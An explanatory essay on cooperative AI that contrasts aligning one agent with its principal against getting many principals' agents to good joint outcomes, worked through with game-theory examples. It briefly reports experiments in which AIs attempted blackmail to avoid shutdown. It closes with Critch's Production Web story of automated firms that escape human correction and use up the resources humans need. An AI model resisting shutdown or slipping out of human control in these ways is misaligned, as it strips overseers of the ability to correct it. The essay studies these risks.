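# Cooperation among many humans and AI systems: the horizontal problem in AI safety

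## Background: agents that act for people and meet each other

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic opened a classified-ads market for the staff of its San Francisco office, in which AI agents did all the trading. Each of the 69 employees who joined had a short interview with Claude, Anthropic's language model, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what tone to take in bargaining. A Claude agent then traded on their behalf. One employee, Rowan, wanted a bike, and another, Celine, had a folding bike that was about ten years old and needed repairs. Celine's agent suggested $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they agreed on $65 after Celine's agent made a counteroffer. Neither agent checked with its human before closing the deal, because the experiment had no step for doing so.

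Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the company ran four versions of the market in parallel. People later honoured the deals from only one version, exchanging real goods. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Rowan also bought Celine's bike in another version, where a weaker Claude model sold it for $38.

Cooperative AI is the study of how people and AI systems whose interests partly conflict can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. A more familiar concern in AI safety is whether a single AI system does what its user wants. Celine's agent may have done exactly what Celine wanted, and Rowan's may have done the same for Rowan, but that doesn't guarantee that two such agents, or two million, will together produce a result their users are glad of.

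Agents with different owners already interact outside experiments, though it is hard to tell how often. Two articles in the trade publication PYMNTS give commercial examples: *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts for companies, and *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) covers a payment service for transactions between agents. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where people can post only through AI assistants, opened in January 2026 and had over 1.5 million registered agents within weeks, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which also mentions disputes about verification and about humans on the platform. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) cautions that the exchanges there may only superficially imitate human conversation. In August, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in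 emerging multiagent systems* (2026) still described true multiagent systems as "in their infancy", but expected many more encounters between agents soon.

### Whose side an agent is on

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field's agenda, describes the human as having normative priority over the machine, meaning that the principal's wishes determine what the agent ought to do.

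Here, an agent is aligned when it tries to do what its principal wants. Many writers use the word more broadly, for AI systems that act on good human values. The narrow sense is closer to loyalty, so a swindler's loyal agent counts as aligned. Celine's aligned agent holds out for a high price, while Rowan's pushes the price down. An aligned agent can also fail to get what its principal wants. The model that sold the bike for $38 may have been as loyal as the one that got $65, but worse at haggling.

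### Common interest, conflict and the large middle

When two agents meet, the outcome depends heavily on how far their principals' interests coincide. Game theorists describe such a meeting as a game, which consists of the players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player values each outcome.

Dafoe and colleagues classify games by how the players' payoffs are related. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone else's, as when two friends separated in a crowd care only about finding each other. Under pure conflict, one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range in between, where the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

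The bike sale belongs in that band. Suppose Celine would have sold the bike for anything above $30, and Rowan would have paid up to $100. (Rowan's agent did advertise a budget of $100, but the $30 is invented.) Any price between those limits leaves both of them better off than no sale, so they share an interest in trading, but they have opposing interests in the price. The sale is worth $70 to them together, and every extra dollar on the price moves one dollar of that from Rowan to Celine. At $65 each gains $35, while at $38 Celine gains $8 and Rowan gains $62.

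Economists call a change a Pareto improvement when it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Selling at either $65 or $38 is a Pareto improvement on not selling, but moving from one price to the other is not, because it makes one party worse off.

To gauge how often players' interests partly conflict and partly align, Dafoe and colleagues count the smallest interesting games, which have two players and two choices each. They replace the payoffs with each player's ranking of the outcomes. This leaves 144 distinct games, in a taxonomy by Robinson and Goforth, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third.

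The count is limited evidence about real life because it treats every possible game as equally important, however often people actually play it. It also excludes a game from the pure-conflict class as soon as both players prefer one outcome to another, however much they disagree about the rest. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe that real life resembles the count, and everyday experience supports them, since even enemies usually want to avoid the most destructive kind of war. Their criticism of AI research rests on separate evidence from a keyword-based analysis of citations. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Famous successes in chess, go and two-player poker had drawn attention to games in which players have nothing to cooperate about.

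### A stable outcome that both sides dislike

Common interest does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, and a sale by post fits it well. Rowan and Celine have agreed on a price and live in different cities. Rowan can send the money or keep it, Celine can send the bike or keep it, and each must choose before knowing what the other has done. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give the game, the possibilities look like this, Rowan's payoff first:

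| | Celine sends | Celine keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowan sends** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Rowan keeps** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Celine sends the bike, Rowan gets 1 by paying and 1.5 by not paying. If Celine keeps the bike, Rowan loses 0.5 by paying and gets 0 by not paying. Not paying is better by 0.5 in both cases, so Rowan does not need to guess what Celine will do. The same reasoning leads Celine to keep the bike. Both get 0, although they could have got 1 each by trading.

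That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. If Rowan alone switched from keeping to sending, Rowan would drop from 0 to −0.5. The outcome where both send is not an equilibrium, because either could switch alone and rise from 1 to 1.5. Moving from both keeping to both sending would be a Pareto improvement, but both would have to switch, and each has a reason to keep.

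Neither player has to be confused or malicious for this to happen. Both know the whole payoff table, and more talk would not help, since either could promise to send the money and then keep it without penalty. The result is the same whether people or their agents choose. An agent that faithfully pursues Rowan's payoff keeps the money, which is why alignment does not by default solve dilemmas of this kind, as C Tilli (2024) points out in *Cooperative AI*.

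The dilemma depends on the rules around it, though. If anyone who keeps the goods must pay a fine of more than 0.5, sending becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Repeated trade can also make honesty worthwhile. In a strategy called tit-for-tat, Celine starts by sending and then copies whatever Rowan did last time. Always cheating earns Rowan 1.5 in the first round and 0 in every later one, while always being honest earns 1 per round. If there is always a one-in-three chance of another round, both earn 1.5 in total on average, and if the chance is higher, honesty earns more. This no longer works if both know which round is the last. Rowan has no reason to be honest in that round, so Celine has none in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

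### What the field studies

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its eight authors worked at the University of Oxford, the AI company DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. They defined the field by its goal of helping people and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare". This goal covers both AI agents that cooperate well and tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as machine translation.

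The goal of joint welfare leaves open how to divide the gains and whose welfare counts. In the bike example, the two sides together gain $70 at either price, so the goal favours a sale over no sale but does not by itself determine whether Celine should get $35 of the gain or $8. Dafoe and colleagues call the problem "relatively well defined" for a given situation and set of agents. The choice of whom to include in that set matters, because a deal can be excellent for everyone in it and bad for the neighbours.

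Dafoe and colleagues organise the work around four capacities, and they use small games to show what goes wrong when each is missing.

Understanding means being able to predict what others will do, often from what they want or believe. Suppose two researchers are each choosing a topic. One has a firm favourite, and the other is happy with either topic as long as they work together. If both pick the favourite, each gets 1. If the easygoing researcher guesses wrong about the colleague's taste and picks the other topic, the payoffs fall to 0 and 0.5, even though the same outcome was best for both.

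Communication helps when players know each other's payoffs but cannot tell which of several equilibria they will reach. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who settles for a hare gets 0. Going after the stag is therefore worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 55% sure that his partner will do the same. Saying "stag" can help them coordinate, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by doing what he announced. Talk helps much less in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each driver has a motive to announce that he will drive straight on and to pretend he didn't hear the other's announcement.

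Commitment is the ability to make a promise or threat that others can rely on. In the sale by post, Celine gains nothing by committing to send the bike unconditionally, because Rowan would then keep the money and get 1.5. She can instead commit to send the bike if and only if Rowan sends the money. Rowan then gets 1 by paying and 0 by not paying, and so pays. Contracts can supply such conditional commitments, and so can a reputation that the trader would hate to lose. Dafoe and colleagues expect software and tamper-resistant hardware to supply more of them.

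Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape the game. A simple example is the rule that everyone drives on the same side of the road. Other institutions punish cheats, as the fine in the postal sale does, or link one encounter to the next, as seller ratings do on eBay. Understanding, communication and commitment are largely skills of the individual agent, whereas institutions require what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective, the view of someone who cares about a whole population and can change the conditions under which its members meet. They cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that changing the game in this way is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

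These capacities can also be used to do harm. An agent that understands others well can deceive them well, and whatever makes its promises credible can do the same for its threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, therefore says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on abilities that raise welfare across many settings than on abilities that are equally useful for manipulation or coercion. Researchers don't yet know whether they can separate the two kinds of ability, and the foundation's own examples show how similar they are.

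The foundation grew out of the 2020 paper, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, GovAI's web summary of the paper. A commentary in *Nature* announced the charity in May 2021, with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the paper, are among the foundation's trustees. The foundation funds grants and doctoral fellowships, and its 2026 seminars have covered reputation among agents, ways to detect collusion, and commitments that leave no party worse off.

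The field's scope is still unsettled. Tilli, who works at the foundation, found several competing definitions on arriving and concluded that researchers had not yet agreed on one. In a comment added in 2025, Tilli put more emphasis on mixed motives as the typical setting, which would leave the relation between one person and one AI system at the edge of the field. Dafoe and colleagues set a similar boundary. They define cooperative AI as taking the agents' preferences as given, and leave the task of making those preferences match a human's to alignment research. They call the alignment task "vertical" and the task of getting several principals to good joint outcomes "horizontal".

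## The vertical and the horizontal problem

Dafoe and colleagues describe a vertical coordination problem as one "where there is a clear principal" and a horizontal one as having "multiple principals whose preferences should be taken into account". Rowan's dealings with Rowan's own agent are vertical because only Rowan's wishes settle what the agent ought to do. If the agent somehow preferred something else, Rowan wouldn't owe it a compromise. Rowan's dealings with Celine are horizontal because neither has the standing to overrule the other, so a good outcome has to be good for both.

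Because of the word "should", anyone who applies the definition has to judge whose preferences ought to count. That is a moral or political judgment, and neither power nor the number of machines settles it.

The two problems call for different tools. A fully aligned agent and its principal have nothing to bargain over because their interests are purely common, which Dafoe and colleagues treat as an edge case of cooperation. Where alignment falls short, the principal can still resort to control, for instance by shutting the agent down. Rowan can't shut down Celine's agent, so Rowan needs offers, promises and some reason to believe the agent's replies. Dafoe and colleagues think that alignment research has given these tools comparatively little attention.

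### People above, agents below

A figure in the 2020 paper shows "vertical" and "horizontal" as directions on the page. One panel has two people who need to resolve something between them. Another has a person above an AI agent, such as an assistant that answers email, and height shows whose wishes have priority. Combining the panels gives two human-AI pairs, with control running down within each pair and cooperation running across between the pairs.

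Cooperation can happen between people or between their AI agents. Rowan and Celine could haggle in person or leave it to their agents. Dafoe and colleagues expect agents to take over more of this cooperation, as fully self-driving cars would by coordinating on the road while their passengers do nothing. In Anthropic's office market, the agents already handled all of it.

Once agents do the bargaining, the two problems start to affect each other. Rowan might be reluctant to push a colleague hard on the price of an old bike. If Rowan and Celine were haggling in the kitchen, that reluctance would soften the haggling directly, but now it helps Celine only if Rowan's agent has picked it up. A vertical shortcoming on one side can therefore give the other side a worse deal.

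### Counting people and machines

Six months earlier, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) had classified much the same problems by how many people and how many AI systems were involved. They examined how AI might contribute to human extinction. They described people as delegating tasks to AI systems, which let them avoid assuming that an AI system has a point of view. Their labels give the number of people first, so "multi/single" means several people sharing one AI system.

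| Arrangement | Example | Several principals? | Several AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person with one assistant | No | No |
| Single/multi | One company with a fleet of delivery robots | No | Yes |
| Multi/single | A family sharing one assistant | Yes | No |
| Multi/multi | Rowan and Celine with an agent each | Yes | Yes |

The horizontal problem of Dafoe and colleagues arises in the two rows with several principals, including the one with a single machine.

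Both counts take some judgement. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single human if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open how to tell when it is. They count machines as separate systems when the links within each are fast compared with the links between them, a condition they call operational separation. By this test, a bank of tightly linked processors running one program is a single system, while a fleet of robots that exchange short radio messages is many systems.

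Most technical research on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with single/single delegation, partly because it is hard to get an AI system to do what even one person wants. Critch and Krueger argue that this arrangement would not last long once somebody could delegate effectively to a powerful system. More people would become involved, because outsiders would want a share of the control and the creators might disagree over how to use the system, particularly if they had not fully expected it to work. There would also be more AI systems, because the creators could make money by selling copies and rival groups would try to build their own.

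They call this the multiplicity thesis. It rests on incentives, which an organisation that guarded its system closely could presumably resist for a while. The copying, at least, is already evident, since all 69 traders in the office market had a Claude agent.

### The same words with other meanings

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, restated the distinction in terms of loyalty in connection with a 2025 talk at DeepMind. The vertical question is whether an AI serves its principal, and the horizontal question is whether a society of loyal agents can avoid systemic conflict. Tang credits the Cooperative AI Foundation with framing the horizontal question, and proposes addressing it with many local AIs that have narrow remits.

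This is close to the 2020 version but narrower, because it assumes the agents are already loyal. Under the older wording, Rowan and Celine have a horizontal problem even if both their agents serve them badly. Tang also calls the vertical question technical and the horizontal one a matter of governance. Dafoe and colleagues don't make that division, since three of their four capacities are largely skills that someone has to build into agents.

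*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) defines vertical and horizontal alignment without referring to a principal. It describes an AI system as a stack of ten layers, from the physical hardware through training and behaviour up to law and social effects. Vertical alignment is coherence within one stack. For example, random noise in training changes the model's internal settings and so its behaviour, while harm that people discover near the top may call for a correction to the training data further down. Horizontal alignment concerns two or more stacks whose actions affect each other, and the aim is for them to interact coherently, cooperatively or at least safely and predictably. Two warehouse robots with the same owner therefore raise a question of horizontal alignment for Perrier but not a horizontal problem for Dafoe and colleagues, and the reverse is true of a family that shares one assistant.

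Other writers start from the structure of organisations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses "vertical misalignment" for misalignment along a hierarchy, either within one entity or between a principal and its agent. Horizontal misalignment is between parties that work at cross purposes, even though they may be contributing to the same higher goals, and neither is subordinate to the other. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, a research group's statement of its plans, reserves "horizontal" for interactions between agents on the same level, which is what most of game theory studies. It uses "vertical" for the relation between a composite agent and its parts, such as a company and its employees, which leaves open whether the whole or the parts should have the final say.

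Dafoe and colleagues, Tang and Perrier all separate the task of getting one system right from the task of getting several parties to coexist, but they disagree about who the parties are. For Dafoe and colleagues they are principals with a claim to consideration, for Tang they are loyal agents, and for Perrier they are AI systems, whoever owns them. The choice of definition affects what counts as progress. A company that teaches its own agents to work together smoothly has improved horizontal alignment in Perrier's sense, but may have done nothing for the people those agents compete with. The 2020 wording from Dafoe and colleagues has the advantage of including those people.

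### Five hard cases

Even so, the 2020 wording is easiest to apply when people and agents are paired one to one. Suppose instead that a family shares one assistant and asks it to book the summer holiday. The mother wants the coast, the son wants the mountains, and each has told the assistant so in private. This problem is horizontal because several people's preferences count, even though no other AI system takes part. It has to be solved before the vertical one, because the assistant cannot follow the instruction "do what your principal wants" until the family has some way of settling the disagreement.

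Lawyers have dealt with this situation before. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, points to the common law on coprincipals, who share a single agent, and to trustees, who may have a duty to deal impartially with all their beneficiaries. Impartiality would stop the assistant from quietly siding with the mother, but it wouldn't settle whether to pick the coast or the mountains. If the family agrees that the parents decide, the assistant has a clear principal again and its task becomes vertical. The son's wishes may still deserve some weight, so the parents, rather than the assistant, now face the horizontal problem.

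A team of agents under one company is vertical by the test of principals, even though several machines have to work together. The company has authority over all of them and can rewrite any agent's instructions. Critch and Krueger warn that large numbers of machines serving a single institution could still cause pollution or waste energy by failing to coordinate. Colleagues can also clash even when they want the same thing. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, involving two people, Alice insists on reviewing a newsletter before Bob sends it. Both may want the best for the newsletter, but Alice may not trust Bob's judgement.

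Giving agents separate targets brings the company closer to a horizontal problem. A purchasing agent told to save money may buy parts that the production agent can't use. Managers can fix that by changing the targets, as long as they agree among themselves. If the sales and safety departments give their agents opposite instructions and nobody can overrule either department, the company is no longer a single principal and looks much more like the quarrelling family. Whether the problem is vertical or horizontal therefore depends on whether one looks at the company as a whole or at the departments within it. Dafoe and colleagues allow for this in a panel of their figure that shows organisations with complex internal structures and further cooperation problems nested within them.

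In the office market, two copies of one model served opposed clients when one Claude agent sold Celine's bike and another bought it. Whether that makes one agent or two is a serious question for lawyers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies and the original could be one agent, because they start out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. In their view, sharing a model doesn't settle the question, because a cluster of AIs may have identical goals, competing goals or a mixture.

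The bike sale is a horizontal problem whether the two copies count as two agents or one, because Rowan and Celine have opposed interests in the price. It is multi/multi if there are two agents and multi/single if there is one, like a solicitor acting for both the buyer and the seller. Copies also raise a vertical worry that unrelated agents might not. Arbel and colleagues trace an AI's objectives to its training, the instructions it receives and its accumulated memories, and two copies share the same training. If that training has left the model too eager to close a deal, both clients have an agent with the same flaw, and neither could discover it by comparing the two agents.

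Suppose a government wants a strip of its neighbour's land and has an AI system plan the attack, which the system does faithfully and well. The vertical problem is solved here, and better control would only make things worse for the neighbour. If the neighbour has no AI of its own, counting who has delegated to what leaves it out and classifies the case as single/single. The problem is still horizontal, because the neighbour's preferences ought to count whether or not it has delegated anything to an AI system. A country without an agent isn't strictly a principal, so the 2020 definition has to be broadened a little to cover people affected by other people's agents.

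Two terms from *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) fit this case better. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. The attack planner is directly aligned but socially misaligned. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes alignment with a user's own preferences from alignment with fundamental human values.

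The word "cooperation" also fits this case poorly. Both governments may prefer a settlement to a war, but the settlement might hand over half the strip, and the neighbour could fairly ask why a threat should be rewarded at all. Saying that both sides' preferences should count does not imply that they count equally, or that every wish counts.

The definition is hardest to apply to an AI with interests of its own, and writers disagree about whether such an AI exists. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it. Arbel and colleagues say that today's AIs already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, and they cite experiments in which AIs attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. One explanation, in *Teaming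 Up with AI* (2026), is that an AI inherits goals from different sources and some of them contradict each other. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a goal can come entirely from training and still be one that the user doesn't share.

If an AI resists shutdown, people have to treat it as another player and work out what it wants, what it would accept and whether it would keep its promises. That alone doesn't make the relation horizontal in the 2020 sense, which also requires that the AI's preferences *should* be taken into account. People bargain with kidnappers, for example, without thinking that the kidnappers' wishes deserve any weight.

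Arbel and colleagues propose, on strategic grounds alone, companies that people own and AIs run. An AI whose company breaks the law would risk losing money and computing power that it needs for its goals. Their reasoning, which they call purely pragmatic, doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. If an AI's welfare did matter morally, the human-AI relation would become fully horizontal. Reshaping the AI's goals to suit its owner would then need a justification, unlike adjusting a spam filter. Dafoe and colleagues leave some room for this because they want to improve the joint welfare of "individuals, humans and machines", but their account of alignment still gives the human priority.

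### Whether the line is artificial

LaCroix's account of alignment gives a reason to doubt that the vertical and horizontal problems are separate. It traces misalignment to three sources: objectives that fail to capture what people want, gaps in what people know about the system, and conflicts among the people whose interests are at stake. A system is therefore always aligned or misaligned for somebody, and it can be aligned for one party but misaligned for another.

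LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. Software that sends patrols wherever past arrests were most frequent may satisfy the department that bought it, but it may also harm a neighbourhood that it marks as high-risk mainly because officers have always made many arrests there. Under the 2020 wording, this conflict between the department and the neighbourhood is horizontal. LaCroix considers it a form of misalignment, which is supposed to be a vertical problem. The vertical question of whether an agent does what its principal wants also seems impossible to answer until someone settles the horizontal one, because the answer depends on who the principal is.

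The objection is right on this point, as the holiday booking shows. Choosing the principals creates winners and losers, and engineers who call a product aligned because it pleases the buyer have already chosen the buyer as the principal.

The best reply is that, although all this is true, the two problems are separate again once each agent has a definite principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront, but loses 3 if both choose the motorway and 2 if both choose the beachfront. Suppose these scores are exactly what the passengers care about. If the other car takes the motorway, a car gets 3 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront. If the other car takes the beachfront, those scores are 6 and 0. The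 motorway is better in both cases, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3.

If the cars had taken different roads, the passengers would have got 6 and 2, an average of 4, and by taking turns over many trips each could have had that average. Neither car disobeyed anyone, so the loss is purely horizontal. If one passenger preferred the scenic road and the car took the motorway anyway, the failure would be vertical, because it would happen even with no other car on the road.

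The example generalises. Sourbut and colleagues construct measures of control and cooperation that can occur in any combination, and they prove that perfect control of every agent is compatible with an arbitrarily large loss of average welfare for the principals. LaCroix's account even gives the reply some support, because it describes the three sources of misalignment as separable in analysis. Reducing one need not reduce the others, although they contribute to each other in practice. The reply requires only this degree of independence between the vertical and horizontal problems.

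The reply has two limitations. Sourbut and colleagues assume exactly one agent per principal, which excludes the quarrelling family. Their measures also cover only the people the modeller lists as principals. If the list omits the aggressor's neighbour, the attack on it appears as perfect control with no cooperation problem.

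## The argument that aligned AIs can still bring about conflict

Suppose engineers solved the vertical problem completely, so that every agent tried to do exactly what its principal wanted. The principals could still end up in conflict with one another. The argument for this has four premises:

1. AI agents will act for principals whose interests partly conflict.
2. An aligned agent pursues the interests of its own principal.
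3. In some environments, when every agent does this faithfully, the outcome is one that all the principals would exchange for another.
4. Aligning an agent does not by itself change the environment.

The environment is everything outside the agents that shapes how they deal with each other, such as the payoffs, what each side knows, whether promises are binding and who enforces the rules. The conclusion is that aligning each agent with its own principal does not ensure peace among all the principals. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue much the same in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, where they hold that a system can match its specification perfectly, including the specified values, and still make things worse once it acts among other systems that adapt.

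The argument is only that aligning AIs does not guarantee they will avoid conflict. One environment in which loyal agents do badly is enough to establish this, but it does not show how common such environments are.

### Two loyal cars and a toll

The two self-driving cars of Sourbut and colleagues are in such an environment. Assume again that each car wants exactly what its passenger wants. The payoffs are then as follows, with the first car's passenger listed first:

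| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Both cars take the motorway, although their passengers would average 4 if the cars split up. The passengers can't get that average by agreeing that one of them will always take the beachfront, because that passenger would get 2 instead of 3 and would refuse. Both would accept a coin toss for the motorway, which is worth 4 to each on average. But the car that lost the toss could get its passenger 3 instead of 2 by joining the other car on the motorway, so a car that served its passenger faithfully would break the deal. Something outside the cars therefore has to enforce the agreement.

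Now suppose the cars stay the same but the rules of the road change. Any car that takes the motorway must pay 2 to the other car, and the passengers value that money on the same scale as the drive. If both cars take the motorway, the payments cancel out.

| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

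Once the cars have split up, neither gains by switching. The car on the beachfront would drop from 4 to 3 if it joined the other on the motorway, and the car on the motorway would drop from 4 to 0 if it joined the other on the beachfront. Although the cars are as loyal as before, sharing the motorway is no longer stable, because either car could go from 3 to 4 by leaving it.

The cars still have to settle which of them takes which road. If they choose without any contact, they may both pick the same one. If each chooses at random, the only stable odds are an 80% chance of the motorway for each car, and the passengers then average 3.2, which is hardly better than having no toll. One car can prevent this by sending a single message telling the other which road it will take. Neither car has a reason to lie, because the new rule makes the two passengers' payoffs equal in every case. A convention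 that the older car takes the motorway would work just as well.

Any toll above 1 and below 6 makes splitting up stable and keeps the average at 4, but the size of the toll changes how much each passenger gets. With a toll of 5, the passenger on the motorway gets 1 and the one on the beachfront gets 7. Passengers who knew in advance which road they would be on could quarrel over the amount, even though both wanted some toll.

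### Loyal agents of considerate people

A loyal agent is only as selfish as its principal, so the argument does not depend on the agents being ruthless. Suppose each passenger values a gain to the other passenger at some fraction of a gain to himself. If the other car is on the motorway, joining it is worth 3 plus that fraction of 3, while taking the beachfront is worth 2 plus that fraction of 6. The beachfront is better when the fraction exceeds one third, so moderately considerate passengers with loyal cars don't need a toll to avoid sharing the motorway. The same threshold applies to Rowan and Celine's sale by post.

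Friends may well care that much about each other, but rival companies and strangers who will never meet again may not. The agent also has to know how considerate its principal is, which is a vertical problem. So the premise that an aligned agent pursues its principal's interests is true by definition, but how much trouble such an agent causes depends on what those interests include.

### One AI for everyone, or one goal for every AI

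One premise of the argument is that agents will act for people with conflicting interests, as they already do in Anthropic's office market. Someone might hope to make this premise false in future by putting a single AI in charge of everything or giving every AI the same goal.

A single controller for both cars would recover the lost welfare by sending them down different roads and alternating which one took the motorway. It would still have to decide how often each passenger got the motorway, so the conflict of interest would remain, and a fault in the controller would affect everyone at once. The larger difficulty is that companies and governments that distrust one another would first have to agree to hand over their decisions, and they would have to solve that horizontal problem without the controller's help.

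Giving the cars a shared goal seems less drastic. Suppose each car gives equal weight to both passengers' payoffs. The total payoff is 8 when they split up, 6 when they share the motorway and 0 when they share the beachfront, so they split up without any toll. But these cars are no longer loyal in the argument's sense, and buyers would notice. If two impartial cars take turns on the motorway, each owner averages 4. If a loyal car meets an impartial one, the loyal car takes the motorway and the impartial car takes the beachfront to keep the total at 8. The loyal car's owner gets 6 and the other gets 2. Two loyal cars get 3 each.

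Each buyer is therefore better off with a loyal car, getting 6 instead of 4 if the other buys an impartial car, and 3 instead of 2 if the other buys a loyal one. Both buy loyal cars and end up with 3. The dilemma now arises when people choose their cars instead of when they drive. A law that allowed only impartial cars would solve it, but such a law is a change to the environment, which is what people need according to the argument.

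A shared goal doesn't guarantee a good result either. After the toll, the two cars have identical payoffs but can still choose the same road by accident. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that agents with almost identical goals can do nearly as badly as possible, even when the game has only one equilibrium.

### From a traffic jam to the real world

The car example shows that the bad environments exist in theory. Trivedi and colleagues give a more realistic example, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure as many tables as possible for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices to match the partly fake demand. Restaurants that are officially full have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system has done what its designers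 specified.

The story also illustrates what Trivedi and colleagues call the self-undermining property of one-sided optimisation. A phantom booking works as long as restaurants trust bookings. The more heavily the reservation systems exploit that trust, the sooner restaurants lose it. Developers who test an agent against records of past behaviour will miss the problem, because the records show how restaurants acted before the agent arrived. The paper calls AI "solipsistic" when people design it this way, as if nobody else would respond to it.

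The real examples fit the argument less neatly. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating, but the sellers who use them presumably like the result, and the losers are customers whom the algorithms never represented. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement have increased polarisation, but engagement is only a proxy for what people want, so a critic can blame the objective. The Flash Crash, in which interacting automated trading systems suddenly destabilised the market, comes closer to a result that the systems' own principals would have wanted to avoid. These cases support the claim that individually successful systems can do harm together, but they are weaker evidence for the narrower claim that loyal agents can leave all their own principals worse off.

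A traffic jam or a lost dinner is also far from conflict in the ordinary sense, but the argument applies equally to environments where the bad outcome is a fight. Two countries may each feel safer with more weapons whatever the other does, so both pay for an arms race neither wanted. Their loyal negotiators may also fail to reach a settlement that both countries would prefer to war, for example because neither side can believe what the other says about its strength.

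### Agents that try to change the rules

The premise about the environment is the easiest to attack, although it is true as stated, since making a car more loyal does not put a toll on the motorway. A loyal and capable car could tell its passenger that a toll would raise both passengers' payoffs from 3 to 4, or it could offer the other car a contract with the same effect. If a court would enforce the contract, a loyal car would have good reason to sign it. In a note on the prisoner's dilemma, Sourbut and colleagues make the related point that there is nothing to do in a true dilemma except defect, and that better cooperative abilities help because agents that have them would not be in a true dilemma.

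Loyal agents therefore have a motive to look for better rules, and they can repair some environments themselves, but only if they have the means, such as a court or a payment system that both sides trust. Somebody also has to pay for the new rules. The toll gains each passenger 1 per trip. If running it cost 1.5 per trip, the joint gain of 2 would cover the cost, but neither passenger would find it worth paying alone. Each might wait for the other to pay, or they might agree to share the cost and then argue about the size of the toll.

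### Whether such an agent was ever aligned

Another objection is that a car can't have been aligned if it got its passenger 3 when 4 was possible. If "aligned" means that a system produces good outcomes for its user, this objection is correct by definition, so the argument's conclusion is false.

Oddly, though, that definition lets a car become misaligned without changing. A car alone on the motorway gets its passenger 6 and counts as aligned. If another car pulls onto the road, the first becomes misaligned, even though it has no better move. To align it again, an engineer would have to install a toll. The definition makes the horizontal problem part of alignment, but someone still has to solve it by the same means as before.

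It is more useful to ask whether the agent could have done better for its principal, given what everyone else was doing. The car on the crowded motorway could not have, because the beachfront would have given its passenger only 2. If the car had turned down an enforceable contract worth 4, we would have good reason to doubt its loyalty or competence.

In 2021, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed over almost exactly this question while discussing a story about automated companies.

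### Critch and Christiano on the Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes ways AI might lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. In one story, the Production Web, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it make deals faster, and the rest have to follow or fall behind. Before long, automated companies in construction, materials and utilities are trading mainly with one another. Their goods are so cheap that regulators, who judge harm by its effect on consumers, have no case against them.

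The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

Critch then changed the details. In one version software replaces the engineers before the managers, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out the individual steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, he catches up, and it doesn't matter who is leading. Anyone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.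 Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI may do little while every company is under the same pressure to produce.

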